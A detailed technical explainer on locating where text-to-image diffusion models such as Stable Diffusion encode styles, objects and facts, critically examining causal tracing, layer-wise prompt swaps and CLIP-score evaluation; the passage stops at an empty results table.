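# Where text-to-image models hold objects, styles and identities: causal localization and what it allows editors to do

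## How a text-to-image model works, and what it means to locate a concept in it

A text-to-image model is a set of neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The best-studied example is Stable Diffusion, which came out in 2022 with weights that anyone could download. It has a text encoder, which converts the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers). It also has a denoising network, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture that fits the prompt remains.

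Causal localization tries to identify which parts of a text-to-image model make a given concept appear. A concept is anything a prompt can ask for and an image can show, such as an object, an attribute, a painter's style, a person, or a fact like who is president of the United States. The researcher changes one part of the model while it runs, such as a layer or the vector of a single word, keeps everything else the same, and checks how the image changes. One reason to do this is practical. A developer who has to remove a living artist's style or update who the model depicts as a head of state would rather alter a few matrices than retrain a model with a billion parameters, but has to know which matrices to alter. Most of the founding experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used early versions of Stable Diffusion. Newer models are built differently, so some of the original questions have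 to be revised before they apply.

### From prompt to picture

When Stable Diffusion 1.4 receives the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh", its text encoder processes the prompt first. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a tokenizer replaces each word or piece of a word with a token, an index in a fixed dictionary. A lookup table then supplies a starting vector for each token, and a transformer revises these vectors according to their context. Every prompt is padded to 77 positions, so the result is always 77 vectors, each with 768 numbers in this model. The encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, and Stable Diffusion's developers left its weights unchanged.

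CLIP's transformer has a causal mask: the vector at each position can take in information from earlier positions and none from later ones. The consequences are easy to miss. In our prompt the vectors for "house" and "style" come out exactly as they would if the prompt ended in "Monet", because the painter's name comes after them. The two prompts part ways only at "Van", and "Gogh" is the first position with access to the whole name. Researchers call it the last subject token, and many of the experiments single it out. (The padding positions come later still, so they carry information about the painter too.)

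The picture starts out as noise in a compressed form rather than as noisy pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper Stable Diffusion is based on, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses images and the other restores them. The denoising then takes place in the compressed space, called the latent space. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the compression shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and leaves 4 channels, so a 512 by 512 pixel image in three colours (786,432 numbers) becomes a 64 by 64 by 4 latent (16,384 numbers). The decoder that turns the finished latent back into pixels never receives the prompt, so whatever makes the house look like a Van Gogh must already be in the latent.

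Between the noise and the finished latent lies a loop, typically of about 50 steps. At each step the denoising network receives the current latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the text vectors $c$, and it predicts the noise in the latent. A sampling rule then removes part of that noise. In training, the developers add known noise $\epsilon$ to the latents of captioned images and adjust the weights so as to minimise the average of

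$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2 .$$

In practice the network makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without. This is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced as a way to trade diversity for quality. During training they discard the condition at random for a fraction of examples (10 per cent in Stable Diffusion 1.4), so that one network learns both tasks. At generation time they combine the two predictions:

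$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing).$$

Here $\varnothing$ stands for the empty condition and $w$ for the strength of the guidance. Some papers instead start from the empty prediction and add the difference between the two predictions, multiplied by a scale $s = 1 + w$, which gives the same result. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) does this for Stable Diffusion XL. The example code for Stable Diffusion sets the scale to 7.5, so the difference that the words make is multiplied by 7.5 at each step. The same multiplier applies when someone alters the prompt's representation inside the network.

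### Inside the U-Net

The denoising network of the early models is a U-Net, named for its shape. Its down blocks process the latent at 64 by 64 positions, then 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8. A middle block works at the coarsest size, and the up blocks then return the latent to 64 by 64. Skip connections send each down block's output directly to the up block of the same size, so fine spatial detail doesn't have to pass through the middle block.

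The blocks contain several kinds of layer, and Wang and Vastola (2022) give their full order in *Stable Diffusion*, a Harvard tutorial. Residual layers take in the step number and apply convolutions, which combine each image position with its near neighbours. Self-attention layers let each position draw on every other, and cross-attention layers let it draw on the words of the prompt. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) counted 70 layers in the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4. These are 22 residual layers and 16 groups of three, each made up of a self-attention layer, a cross-attention layer and a small feedforward network, in that order. Six of the groups are in the down blocks, one is in the middle and nine are in the up blocks.

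Cross-attention deserves its formula, because so much of the localization work tampers with it. For one layer, write $\varphi(z_t)$ for the image features that arrive there, one vector per position, and $c$ for the text vectors. The layer has three weight matrices and computes queries, keys and values:

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W_K\,c, \qquad V = W_V\,c,$$

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V .$$

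The product $QK^{\top}$ gives each image position a score for each of the 77 token positions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, keeps the scores in a reasonable range. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and each image position then receives the weighted average of the value vectors. A patch of wall may draw mostly on the value vector for "house", and a patch of sky on the one for "Gogh".

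Only the queries depend on the image. Each layer computes its keys and values from the prompt with one matrix multiplication each, so they stay the same at all 50 steps. This means an experimenter can give one layer the keys and values of a different prompt without changing anything else. It also means that making the layer treat "Van Gogh" as if it were "a painting" is a linear problem, which an editor can solve exactly in a single calculation.

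### The models that recur

The architecture described above applies to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. The other models that matter for localization differ in the text encoder, the denoiser, or both.

| Model | Text encoder | Denoiser | How the text gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L | U-Net, 860 million parameters | cross-attention |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | U-Net, 865 million | cross-attention |
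| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | U-Net, 2.6 billion | cross-attention, plus one summary vector |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | U-Net | cross-attention |
| PixArt-α | T5-XXL | diffusion transformer, 600 million | cross-attention |
| Stable Diffusion 3, 3.5 | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG and T5-XXL | diffusion transformer, up to 8 billion | joint attention, plus one summary vector |
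| FLUX | CLIP and T5 | diffusion transformer | joint attention, plus one summary vector |

OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP. T5 is a different sort of encoder, which Google trained on text alone. *oboro* (2025) gives the version in Stable Diffusion 3 as 4.7 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the whole U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The case for using T5 came from *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper on Google's Imagen model. T5 and CLIP did about equally well there on simple captions, but human judges preferred the pictures made with T5 on a set of hard, compositional prompts. T5 also has no causal mask, which matters most for localization because information about the painter can flow backwards into "house" and "style", and the last subject token loses its special position.

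Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, gave Stable Diffusion XL a second text encoder and a single vector that summarises the prompt and reaches the U-Net outside the cross-attention layers. If an experimenter changes only what the cross-attention layers receive, the original prompt can still affect the image through that vector.

Diffusion transformers depart further from the earlier design. PixArt-α still has separate cross-attention layers, so the old experiments carry over fairly directly, but Stable Diffusion 3 has no such layers. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, argued that feeding a fixed text representation into the denoiser is "not ideal". Their network puts text and image tokens into one sequence and lets each attend to the other, with separate weights for the two kinds. The text vectors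 therefore change from block to block as they absorb information from the unfinished image. FLUX also joins the two sequences. Researchers can still test which block of such a model matters for style, but they cannot simply give that block the prompt in its original form, because the text vectors have already mixed with the image vectors by then. Text encoders are changing too. Qwen-Image, a newer model, takes its text vectors from a vision-language model (*DiTailed*, 2026).

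### Three meanings of "the style is in layer 8"

The phrase is a fair summary of how people talk about one well-known result. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the prompt "A house in the style of Van Gogh". They then gave a chosen cross-attention layer the prompt "a painting" instead, while the other layers kept the original. When the chosen layer was number 8, the Van Gogh look disappeared. (The number counts cross-attention layers only, and for their measurements over many prompts they swapped two neighbouring layers, beginning with 8.)

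A reader could take "Van Gogh's style is in layer 8" to mean that the information is stored there. Then the weights of layer 8 would encode what his pictures look like, including the swirling sky and thick strokes, and a model without those weights could no longer produce them.

A weaker reading is that the information enters the image at layer 8. In Stable Diffusion 1, all text reaches the image through the 16 cross-attention layers, where *A-STAR* (2023) says "explicit text infusion happens". Layer 8 might be the one that passes on the part of the text vectors that matters for style. The knowledge itself could then be earlier, in the text encoder, or later, in residual layers that turn a faint signal into brushstrokes.

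The weakest claim is that changing layer 8 changes the style. This claim is about control, and it is the only one the experiment establishes. It is compatible with the other two claims but does not imply either. A layer could control style without storing it, as a light switch controls a lamp without storing electricity.

Papers often switch between these readings. The 2023 paper by Basu and colleagues, for example, concludes from an intervention on activations that the first self-attention layer of the U-Net "stores style related knowledge". Yet that layer comes before the first cross-attention layer, so within a single step, no text has reached the image when it runs. Any information about Van Gogh in its activations must have come from the latent, which earlier steps had already begun to turn into a Van Gogh. Copying those activations into another run is a little like copying part of the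 picture. The intervention shows that the layer's activations can control style, but it gives very little reason to think that the layer's weights contain the style.

Control may be all an editor needs. If changing two matrices reliably removes the style and damages nothing else, it hardly matters where the knowledge is stored. It starts to matter when somebody finds another way to produce the style. Control demonstrated with one family of prompts may not hold for a prompt that elicits the same brushstrokes differently, whereas information removed from the weights is unavailable to every prompt. People who say that a model has "forgotten" an artist are claiming that the information is no longer stored there, but they usually have evidence only for control.

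### Direct and indirect effects

Most of these experiments use the logic of mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference. A mediator lies between a cause and its outcome and passes on some of the cause's effect. For example, rain makes the drive to work longer, partly because people drive more slowly on wet roads and partly because some who would have cycled take the car. The number of cars on the road is therefore a mediator between the rain and the length of the drive.

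Suppose the drive takes 30 minutes on a dry day and 50 on a wet one. The indirect effect of rain is the change in drive time when the road stays dry but carries as many cars as rain would have brought. If the drive then takes 40 minutes, the indirect effect is 10 minutes. The direct effect is the change when it rains but traffic stays at its dry-day level. If the drive then takes 36 minutes, the direct effect is 6 minutes. The two effects add up to 16 minutes rather than the full 20, because heavy traffic slows the drive more on a wet road than on a dry one. The layers of a neural network also interact, so it may be impossible to say what share of a style each layer contributes.

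In a text-to-image model, the words "Van Gogh" are the cause, the picture is the outcome, and the activations of any layer can serve as the mediator. In causal tracing, the researcher corrupts the words with noise so that the style is lost, then restores one layer's activations from a clean run and checks whether that is enough to bring the style back. This measures an indirect effect, which is the words' influence on the picture through that layer.

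The layer-wise prompt swap, as in the experiment with layer 8, works in the opposite direction. It removes the words "Van Gogh" from a few layers and leaves them in all the others. The 2024 paper by Basu and colleagues describes this as measuring the direct effect of the layers, because the researchers change a layer's input and observe the result, with no corrupted run to repair. A statistician might object to the name. If the words are the cause, their direct effect is whatever bypasses the layer, whereas the swap removes the contribution that passes through it. In the cycling example, the swap compares an ordinary wet day (50 minutes) with a wet day on which the cyclists kept cycling (36), and gets 14 minutes rather than 10 for the same mediator. The swap tests whether the picture needs the layer's share of the text, which matters more than what the effect is called.

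A layer can easily pass one test and fail the other. If several layers each carry enough of the style to reproduce it on their own, restoring any one of them will bring the style back, even though removing that layer may change nothing. Causal tracing and prompt swaps can therefore both be right, even though they point to different places in nearly identical models.

### The CLIP score and its weakness for style

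To judge whether the style appears in each of thousands of pictures, researchers mostly use the CLIP score. CLIP turns an image into one vector and a text into another, and the score is the similarity between the two. In causal tracing, Basu and colleagues define a layer's indirect effect as the difference between the scores of the restored and corrupted pictures, both measured against the original caption.

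The scores that separate success from failure fall within a narrow range. When the same researchers edited Stable Diffusion to remove the styles of 50 artists at once, the average score of its pictures against the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21, and by their account the model no longer imitated those artists. The gap is similar for facts. Before an edit, the model's pictures of officeholders scored 0.28 against captions with the outdated name and 0.22 against captions with the correct one. Because these gaps are so small, the choice of cut-off matters a great deal. To set theirs, the researchers had people judge pictures for ten prompts per attribute and took the lowest average score among the layers that passed.

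This problem affects style more than objects. A cat is either in the picture or not, but a picture can be slightly like a Van Gogh, and a caption such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" gets part of its score from the house. To find the controlling layers, the 2024 paper selects those whose swap produces the lowest score against the original prompt. A swap that removed the house along with the brushwork, or garbled the whole picture, would also lower the score, so the wrong layers could be selected. The test is also somewhat circular, because one CLIP model scores pictures that another CLIP model helped to produce.

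The CLIP score also does not track what people like. Podell and colleagues asked users to choose among pictures from four systems. Stable Diffusion XL with and without an extra refinement stage together took about 85 per cent of the votes, against 8 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 7 per cent for Stable Diffusion 2.1. CLIP scores did not reflect the improvement.

The obvious remedy is to use human judges, as Basu and colleagues did in 2024. Five people looked at 132 pairs of pictures, made with and without the prompt swap, and confirmed a change in the intended attribute in 92.58 per cent of cases. This is much better evidence than a drop in the second or third decimal place. But the judges were asked only whether the style, object or fact had changed, and an editor also needs to know whether the rest of the picture stayed the same.

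## Restoring clean activations: the text encoder against the U-Net

In their 2023 paper, Basu and colleagues tested each layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to see whether restoring its clean activations alone could bring back a concept they had corrupted in the prompt. Many layers in the U-Net could do this, and they differed between styles, objects, colours and actions. In the text encoder, only one layer could, and it was the same one every time. This made the encoder seem the natural place to edit, and DiffQuickFix, the paper's editing method, edits that layer directly. It is much less certain that the result is related to where the model stores its knowledge.

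### Three runs of one prompt

Take the prompt "Airplane in the style of Van Gogh". In the clean run the model draws the picture as usual, and the researchers save the activations of every layer. In the corrupted run they add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of "Van" and "Gogh", the vectors that the lookup table supplies before the encoder's first layer. The model then draws something with no trace of Van Gogh. In the restored run they leave the noise in place but overwrite the output of a single layer $a_i$ with the output that the same layer had in the clean run:

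$$\epsilon_\theta^{\text{restored}}[a_i] \leftarrow \epsilon_\theta^{\text{clean}}[a_i].$$

With one layer restored, the other layers compute their activations from the corrupted prompt and that layer's clean activations. If the original brushwork returns, the restored layer counts as a "causal state" for style. The researchers then repeat the test on the next layer.

In the U-Net, the researchers restore clean activations at each denoising step, for all image positions together. The text encoder runs once per image, so one restoration carries through all the denoising steps, but they restore only one token position at a time. The encoder has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP (a small feedforward network), so there are 24 candidate layers to restore for each token.

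The score for a layer is its average indirect effect. With $c$ for the original caption and $x_0$ for a finished picture, it is the mean over all captions of

$$\mathrm{CLIPScore}\big(x_0^{\text{restored}}(a_i),\, c\big) - \mathrm{CLIPScore}\big(x_0^{\text{corr}},\, c\big).$$

The corrupted picture is the same whichever layer Basu and colleagues restore, so they rank layers by the first term alone. The first version of their paper took the absolute value of the difference, which would have raised a layer's score if restoring it made the picture even less like the caption. They dropped the absolute value in the ICLR 2024 version.

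The captions come from templates, such as "A photo of an apple in a kitchen". There are 168 for objects, 560 for style, 560 for colour and 56 for action. The list of 24 objects includes "tv" twice, so only 161 of the object captions are distinct. The researchers also wrote captions for viewpoint and for the number of objects, but dropped them because the unedited model often got them wrong, and restoring activations from a clean run can't bring back a concept that the clean run lacks.

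| Attribute | Captions | Make-up | A U-Net layer that restores it | A U-Net layer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 168 | 24 objects in 7 places | second residual layer of the second down block | first cross-attention layer |
| Style | 560 | 80 objects in 7 styles | first self-attention layer | sixth cross-attention layer |
| Colour | 560 | 80 objects in 7 colours | a feedforward layer in the second down block | feedforward layer of the middle block |
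| Action | 56 | 14 animals, 4 actions | cross-attention layer of the middle block | sixth cross-attention layer |

### Scattered in the U-Net, single in the encoder

Causal states appeared in all three parts of the 70-layer U-Net, most densely in the up blocks. Some were specific to one attribute, with the first self-attention layer restoring only style and the middle block's cross-attention layer restoring only action. Others were general. According to Basu's slides on this work, *Interpretable Generative AI*, the second residual layer of the second down block restored all four attributes. Most cross-attention layers failed to restore attributes, which surprised the researchers because the text reaches the image through these layers.

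The effect was much more localized in the text encoder, where only the first self-attention layer restored the concept, and only at the last subject token. Basu shows this with the prompt "Photo of a bottle in a room". Restoring that layer at "bottle" brings back the bottle, but restoring it at any of the first three tokens or at "room" does not. Restoring the ninth self-attention layer fails at every position tried.

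Basu and colleagues call this a stark contrast with language models. Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing for GPT models in 2022 and used it to trace facts to MLP layers in the middle of the network.

### Does the first layer store anything?

The researchers add noise to the word embeddings, which the first self-attention layer processes next. The only layer that can repair the damage is therefore the one closest to where the noise was added, which is a reason to be cautious about calling it a store of knowledge.

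Restoring an early layer has a large built-in advantage over restoring a late one. Each encoder layer adds its output to a running vector at every token position, and later positions read from earlier ones. When the first self-attention layer adds the correct output at "bottle", the 23 layers after it can use the repaired vector, and so can the later positions, which hold "in a room" and the padding. By the ninth self-attention layer, wrong additions have accumulated at "bottle", and later positions could already have copied from it in eight earlier self-attention layers, so a correct addition at that one position comes too late. This would happen even if knowledge of bottles were spread evenly across the layers.

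The position is just as easy to explain. The causal mask prevents tokens before "bottle" from receiving any information about it, and restoring "room" leaves the corrupted "bottle" in place. In a two-token name such as "Van Gogh", the first self-attention layer is where "Gogh" can first combine with "Van", so the result suggests that the encoder has enough information at that layer to identify the painter. Identifying him takes much less information than representing what his paintings look like.

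Adding the noise after the fourth block, instead of before the first, could test whether the first layer stores information or is only where the noise enters. If the only causal state then moved to the fifth block, tracing would be locating where the noise enters. If the first layer held something that no other layer had, noise added later should be much harder to repair at any layer. Basu and colleagues always add the noise at the bottom of the encoder, so their data cannot be used to decide between these explanations.

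Edits to the text encoder's MLP layers can change what the model draws, even though tracing had classed all of these layers as non-causal. In *ReFACT*, Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) rewrote a single MLP matrix in the text encoder of the same Stable Diffusion 1.4. Layer 9 worked best for one set of edits, such as making roses blue by default, and layer 7 for another, such as changing who is Prince of Wales. The share of pictures showing the new content rose from 4 to 98 per cent for the first set and from 1 to 93 per cent for the second. Edits to facial emotions were an exception and worked better in lower layers.

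ReFACT's results show that the first self-attention layer isn't the only place from which one can control what the encoder outputs about a subject. Basu and colleagues found that edits to the later self-attention layers changed nothing, but they didn't try the MLPs in that comparison. ReFACT's results don't prove that layers 7 and 9 store facts. The method searches for whatever vector makes the encoder produce the desired output, and such a search may succeed at a layer that only passes information along.

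Work on language models has found the same gap between tracing and editing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing results explained at most an additional 3.2 per cent of the variance in edit success after accounting for the choice of layer. The link was strongest for a task in which the model received the noised subject as input, and the researchers attributed this to the noise. Tracing was therefore a slightly better guide to repairing noised prompts than to editing a model that reads normal ones. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues that restoring activations identifies where information takes effect during a run, but that finding its source requires evidence from the weights themselves.

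The contrast with language models is also weaker than it looks, because the experiments differ in at least three ways. Meng and colleagues traced facts, while none of the 1,344 captions in the image study tests factual knowledge. (The image study's researchers later edited facts, but at a layer they had located by tracing objects, styles, colours and actions.) A language model also has to carry its answer to the end of the prompt, where it predicts the next word, whereas the U-Net reads the encoder's vectors at all 77 positions. Finally, Meng and colleagues restored MLP layers in groups of ten neighbours rather than one at a time. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which follows their procedure, explains that a single MLP or attention layer contributes too little to recover the answer. The CLIP encoder has only 12 blocks, so a group of ten would cover most of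 it.

### Why so many U-Net layers are enough on their own

*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) describes activation patching as a search for components that are sufficient to alter the output, and many components can be sufficient at once. If several layers pass the same information along in sequence, restoring any one of them can correct the output, even if they don't each store that information independently. Restoring one layer can also correct the output when each layer does store the information independently, so a list of sufficient layers can't distinguish between the two cases.

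For most of the U-Net, the first picture seems more accurate, because the restored activations contain so much information. The second residual layer of the second down block, which worked for all attributes, outputs 640 channels at 32 by 32 positions. At every step, the researchers copy all 655,360 of these numbers from the clean run, forty times as many as the latent contains. After the first few steps, they encode a half-finished image that already contains the apple or the vase.

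Basu and colleagues' formula for the restored run replaces the layer's activations with clean ones in both of the predictions that classifier-free guidance combines. One of these predictions doesn't use the prompt, so its clean and corrupted activations differ only because the latents differ. Restoring the layer there can add only information about the clean run's image.

An experiment in the appendix fits this account. The researchers restored the same residual layer but replaced the entire text with noise, instead of just the subject's words, at all later cross-attention layers. The object still appeared. They conclude that the text "can be completely bypassed" when certain layers are active. That is slightly too strong, since three cross-attention layers come before the restored layer and would have kept the prompt. But it is hard to see how the object could come back unless the copied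 activations already depicted it. The experiment is good evidence that these activations carry the object, but it doesn't show that the layer's weights store the object's appearance.

In the corrupted run, all 16 cross-attention layers receive damaged text. When one is restored, the other 15 still push the picture away from Van Gogh at every step, and guidance amplifies the push. The failure of these single-layer restorations therefore shows that no one cross-attention layer can usually outweigh the rest, not that cross-attention is unimportant for style.

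The comparison may also favor residual layers because of how the code defines a layer's output. The layer names in the paper match the modules of Diffusers, the standard code library for these models. In Diffusers, a residual layer's output includes its input, whereas an attention layer's output is only what the layer adds. If the researchers copied module outputs, as the names suggest, then restoring a residual layer replaced the whole main path at that point, while restoring an attention layer replaced one small contribution to it. Residual layers would then do better almost regardless of what they compute.

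Restoring one activation at a single denoising step can help distinguish where a signal originates from where it is only passed along. *Meltdown* (2026) used this method on a model that generates 3D shapes from point clouds, where a small disturbance of the input can make the shape fall apart. Among 512 places where the input enters the network, only the cross-attention output in block 4 at the first step repaired the shape when restored. A wider search of 4,864 activations for each random seed found other places that helped, but these were carrying the signal from block 4 downstream. Basu and colleagues restored each layer at all steps together, so they could not make this distinction, and the scatter in the U-Net does not establish that it has separate stores.

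### How much hangs on the noise, the captions and the cut-off

Basu and colleagues don't give the strength of their noise, though the results must depend on it. Weak noise would leave the word partly intact, so restoring any one of many layers would seem to recover it. Very strong noise would give the encoder a vector unlike any it was trained on, and restoring one layer might then never be enough. In models that answer questions about images, changing the procedure did change the result. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) applied the standard noise procedure to these models and found no causal states, even when restoring ten layers at a time. A modified procedure then found them in early MLP layers, restoring one layer at a time.

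The captions are a further limitation because each attribute has just one template, and the location found can depend on the wording. In language models, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16 with one phrasing, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. The encoder result is probably less sensitive to wording, since it held for four different templates. The U-Net results lack this support. Every style caption contains "in the style of", so a layer that seems specific to style could be specific to that phrase.

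Painters' styles may also differ in how many layers they depend on. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) used a different method on PixArt-α and found that Picasso's style depended on 6 to 8 blocks and Van Gogh's on about 12. The 2023 study pooled six painters and the baroque into one attribute. It also based its cut-off on layers that human raters had accepted for all ten test prompts, so a layer that mattered only for Van Gogh would not have affected the cut-off.

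There are also reasons to doubt that cut-off. In the ICLR version, Basu and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP scores differ only slightly between faithful and unfaithful restored pictures. Each attribute also has its own threshold, so when they report that the first self-attention layer is causal for style but not for colour, they are comparing scores on two sets of captions with two different cut-offs. A layer just below the cut-off also gets the same label as one that has no effect. CLIP also measures style poorly, so Zarei and colleagues switched to a measure built for comparing artistic styles.

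I trust the broad result, that restoration works at many places in the U-Net and hardly anywhere in the text encoder, much more than any entry in the list of U-Net layers, because it is easy to see whether a picture contains a bottle, and a modest shift in the threshold would not turn one causal state into twelve.

### Stable Diffusion XL, DeepFloyd and later models

In the 2023 paper, the researchers also found the single causal state in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a different and larger CLIP text encoder (46 layers by their count). Restoring the first self-attention layer worked, but restoring the fourth or the tenth did not. In 2024, Basu and colleagues confirmed the result for versions 1.5 and 2.1 but found no single causal state in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion XL or DeepFloyd. The U-Net results also differed, with about 5 per cent of XL's U-Net layers causal and no strong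 causal states in DeepFloyd's U-Net.

In their explanation, the single state arises only when a model uses CLIP by itself. That fits the four models, and the encoders' designs suggest why. XL reads its prompt through two encoders, so restoring a state in one would leave the other's output corrupted. DeepFloyd's T5 has no causal mask, so its first layer can spread the noise from "bottle" to every position in the prompt, and restoring one position cannot remove the noise from the rest. These different routes for the noise would be enough to explain the results even if XL and DeepFloyd store knowledge the same way as Stable Diffusion 1.4. This again suggests that the experiment follows the prompt's path through the encoder.

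The low share in XL's U-Net may have a similar cause. XL has 70 cross-attention layers, compared with 16 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a single layer probably makes up a smaller part of the whole, and restoring it has to outweigh more layers that are still corrupted.

A later experiment shows that a model can have a layer with strong control even after a finding of "no strong causal states". Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, looked for the layers that decide which word appears in the picture, for example on a sign. They also copied one layer's activations between runs, but with three changes. The other run used a real prompt with a different word instead of added noise. They copied only the keys and values that the layer computes from the text, not the image features. They scored the result with a program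 that reads the letters in the picture.

In DeepFloyd, one layer out of 22 responded strongly. Giving it the keys and values for the new word raised that word's letter-matching score from 0.24 to 0.48, out of a maximum of 1, and lowered the old word's score from 0.55 to 0.26. The researchers also found one such layer out of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3 and three neighbouring ones out of 70 in XL. Lettering is an unusual concept, and these layers may have no special role for painters or animals. Still, a cleaner intervention and a stricter test found a distinct layer that controls lettering in DeepFloyd, where earlier tests with noise and CLIP scores had seemed to show no localization. The 2024 failure may therefore be partly due to the method rather than the model.

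Work on newer diffusion transformers has moved further from the original procedure. Zarei and colleagues studied PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA, which uses a small language model as its text encoder. They measured how much each block's attention passes from the concept's words into the image, without adding noise, and then withheld those words from the highest-scoring blocks. Knowledge was concentrated in a narrow set of blocks in SANA and more diffuse in PixArt-α, so its location varies even among transformers. *DifFRACT* (2026) studies sparse features instead of whole layers. Its researchers trained transcoders, which use such features to imitate part of a network, on FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and used them to trace how one feature influences another. Two of their findings from FLUX.1 schnell also held in FLUX.1 dev, but in Stable Diffusion 3.5 they held only in direction.

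## Giving different prompts to different layers

Researchers using causal tracing, which damages the prompt and then repairs one layer, had found no single layer to edit in Stable Diffusion XL or DeepFloyd. So in 2024 Basu and colleagues left the prompt intact for most of the network and gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a similar prompt without the concept. Their algorithm, LocoGen, tries this swap on every group of neighbouring layers of a given size and selects the group where it best removes the concept. In four models, it selected groups of two to five layers. In a fifth, DeepFloyd, the selected layers varied with the prompt.

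### Sliding a window over the layers

LocoGen needs pairs of prompts. For a style, "A house in the style of Van Gogh" is paired with "a painting". For an object, the second prompt is more general or just different, so "r2d2" becomes "robot", "nemo" becomes "fish" and "cat" becomes "dog". For a fact, the second prompt is the up-to-date answer, such as "Joe Biden" for "The President of the United States" (the paper dates from 2024). In a model with $M$ cross-attention layers, the search runs as follows.

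1. Place a window of $m$ adjacent layers at the start of the network, beginning with $m = 1$.
2. For each pair, draw a picture from fixed starting noise. The layers in the window receive the text vectors $c'$ of the partner prompt, and all the others receive the vectors $c$ of the original.
3. Compute the CLIP score of each picture, against the original prompt for styles and objects and against the partner prompt for facts, and take the average.
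4. Move the window along by one layer and repeat, until all $M-m+1$ positions have a score.
5. Pick the position with the lowest average for styles and objects, or the highest for facts. If that average passes a threshold, these are the controlling layers. If not, widen the window by one layer and start again.

The swap affects only one of the two predictions that guidance combines:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, c', t) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, c', t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big).$$

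The last term, the prediction without a prompt, does not contain $c'$. Unlike in causal tracing, the experimenter copies no image features from another run and changes only the text given to the window, which makes this a much cleaner intervention.

The fifth step warrants some suspicion, though, because LocoGen will return some set of layers for nearly every concept, as long as the threshold can be reached. The widest possible window covers the whole network, and swapping the prompt in every layer will remove Van Gogh from almost any picture. The finding is that $m$ was small, and its size depends on the threshold the researchers chose.

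The partner prompt for styles also varies. The paper's appendix gives "a painting", while the poster by Basu and colleagues gives "a painting of a house". The short version removes the house as well as the painter from the window's prompt, so some of the fall in the CLIP score could come from a less convincing house. The long version is the better test because it removes only the painter.

### What the adjacency rule saves and what it may miss

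Without the rule that the layers must be neighbours, the search would soon become impossible. Stable Diffusion XL has 70 cross-attention layers, so a window of three has 68 positions, whereas there are

$$\binom{70}{3} = 54{,}740$$

ways to choose any three layers. Staniszewski and colleagues needed about 10.4 seconds to edit one picture in XL by a similar swap. At that speed the 68 windows take 12 minutes for one prompt, and the 54,740 triples take six and a half days. With five layers the comparison is between 66 windows and 12.1 million sets, or about four years of computing per prompt.

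The saving from testing only neighbouring pairs matters much less in Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose 16 cross-attention layers form 15 neighbouring pairs and only 120 pairs in total. A researcher could test all 120 in an afternoon and find out whether the best pair is a neighbouring one.

The layers where a concept enters might not be consecutive. Because of the U-Net's skip connections, a concept could enter once on the way down and again on the way up. Suppose a style came in at layers 3 and 12. No narrow window would remove it, so the search would widen until the window covered both, along with the eight irrelevant layers between them. LocoGen's result would then make the concept look spread out when it had only two entry points. A milder version of this error may affect any result with a wide window, since one or two layers in the middle can have no effect on the concept. Layers with consecutive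 numbers are also not always close together. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a whole up block with no cross-attention sits between layers 6 and 7.

### Which layers, by name

The layer numbers are easy to misread because the appendix of the 2024 paper uses two numbering schemes. For XL, it numbers the cross-attention layers from 0 to 69. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and OpenJourney, it numbers each layer's key and value matrices separately, from 0 to 31. A reader who looks up "layer 8" in the second list will find a key matrix in the third down block, on the wrong side of the U-Net.

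Two things speak against using the entry numbers. The algorithm slides its window over layers, not matrices. And in Stable Diffusion 2.1 the window for facts starts at 7, which in the list is a value matrix, so a window of three entries would take one layer's value matrix without its key matrix. The table below therefore counts whole layers from 0, as the XL list does, and gives the module names from Diffusers. (The paper's formulas count from 1, which would move every entry back by one layer. Anyone who wants to reuse the numbers should make one test swap and look at the picture.)

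| Model | Concept | Layers | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
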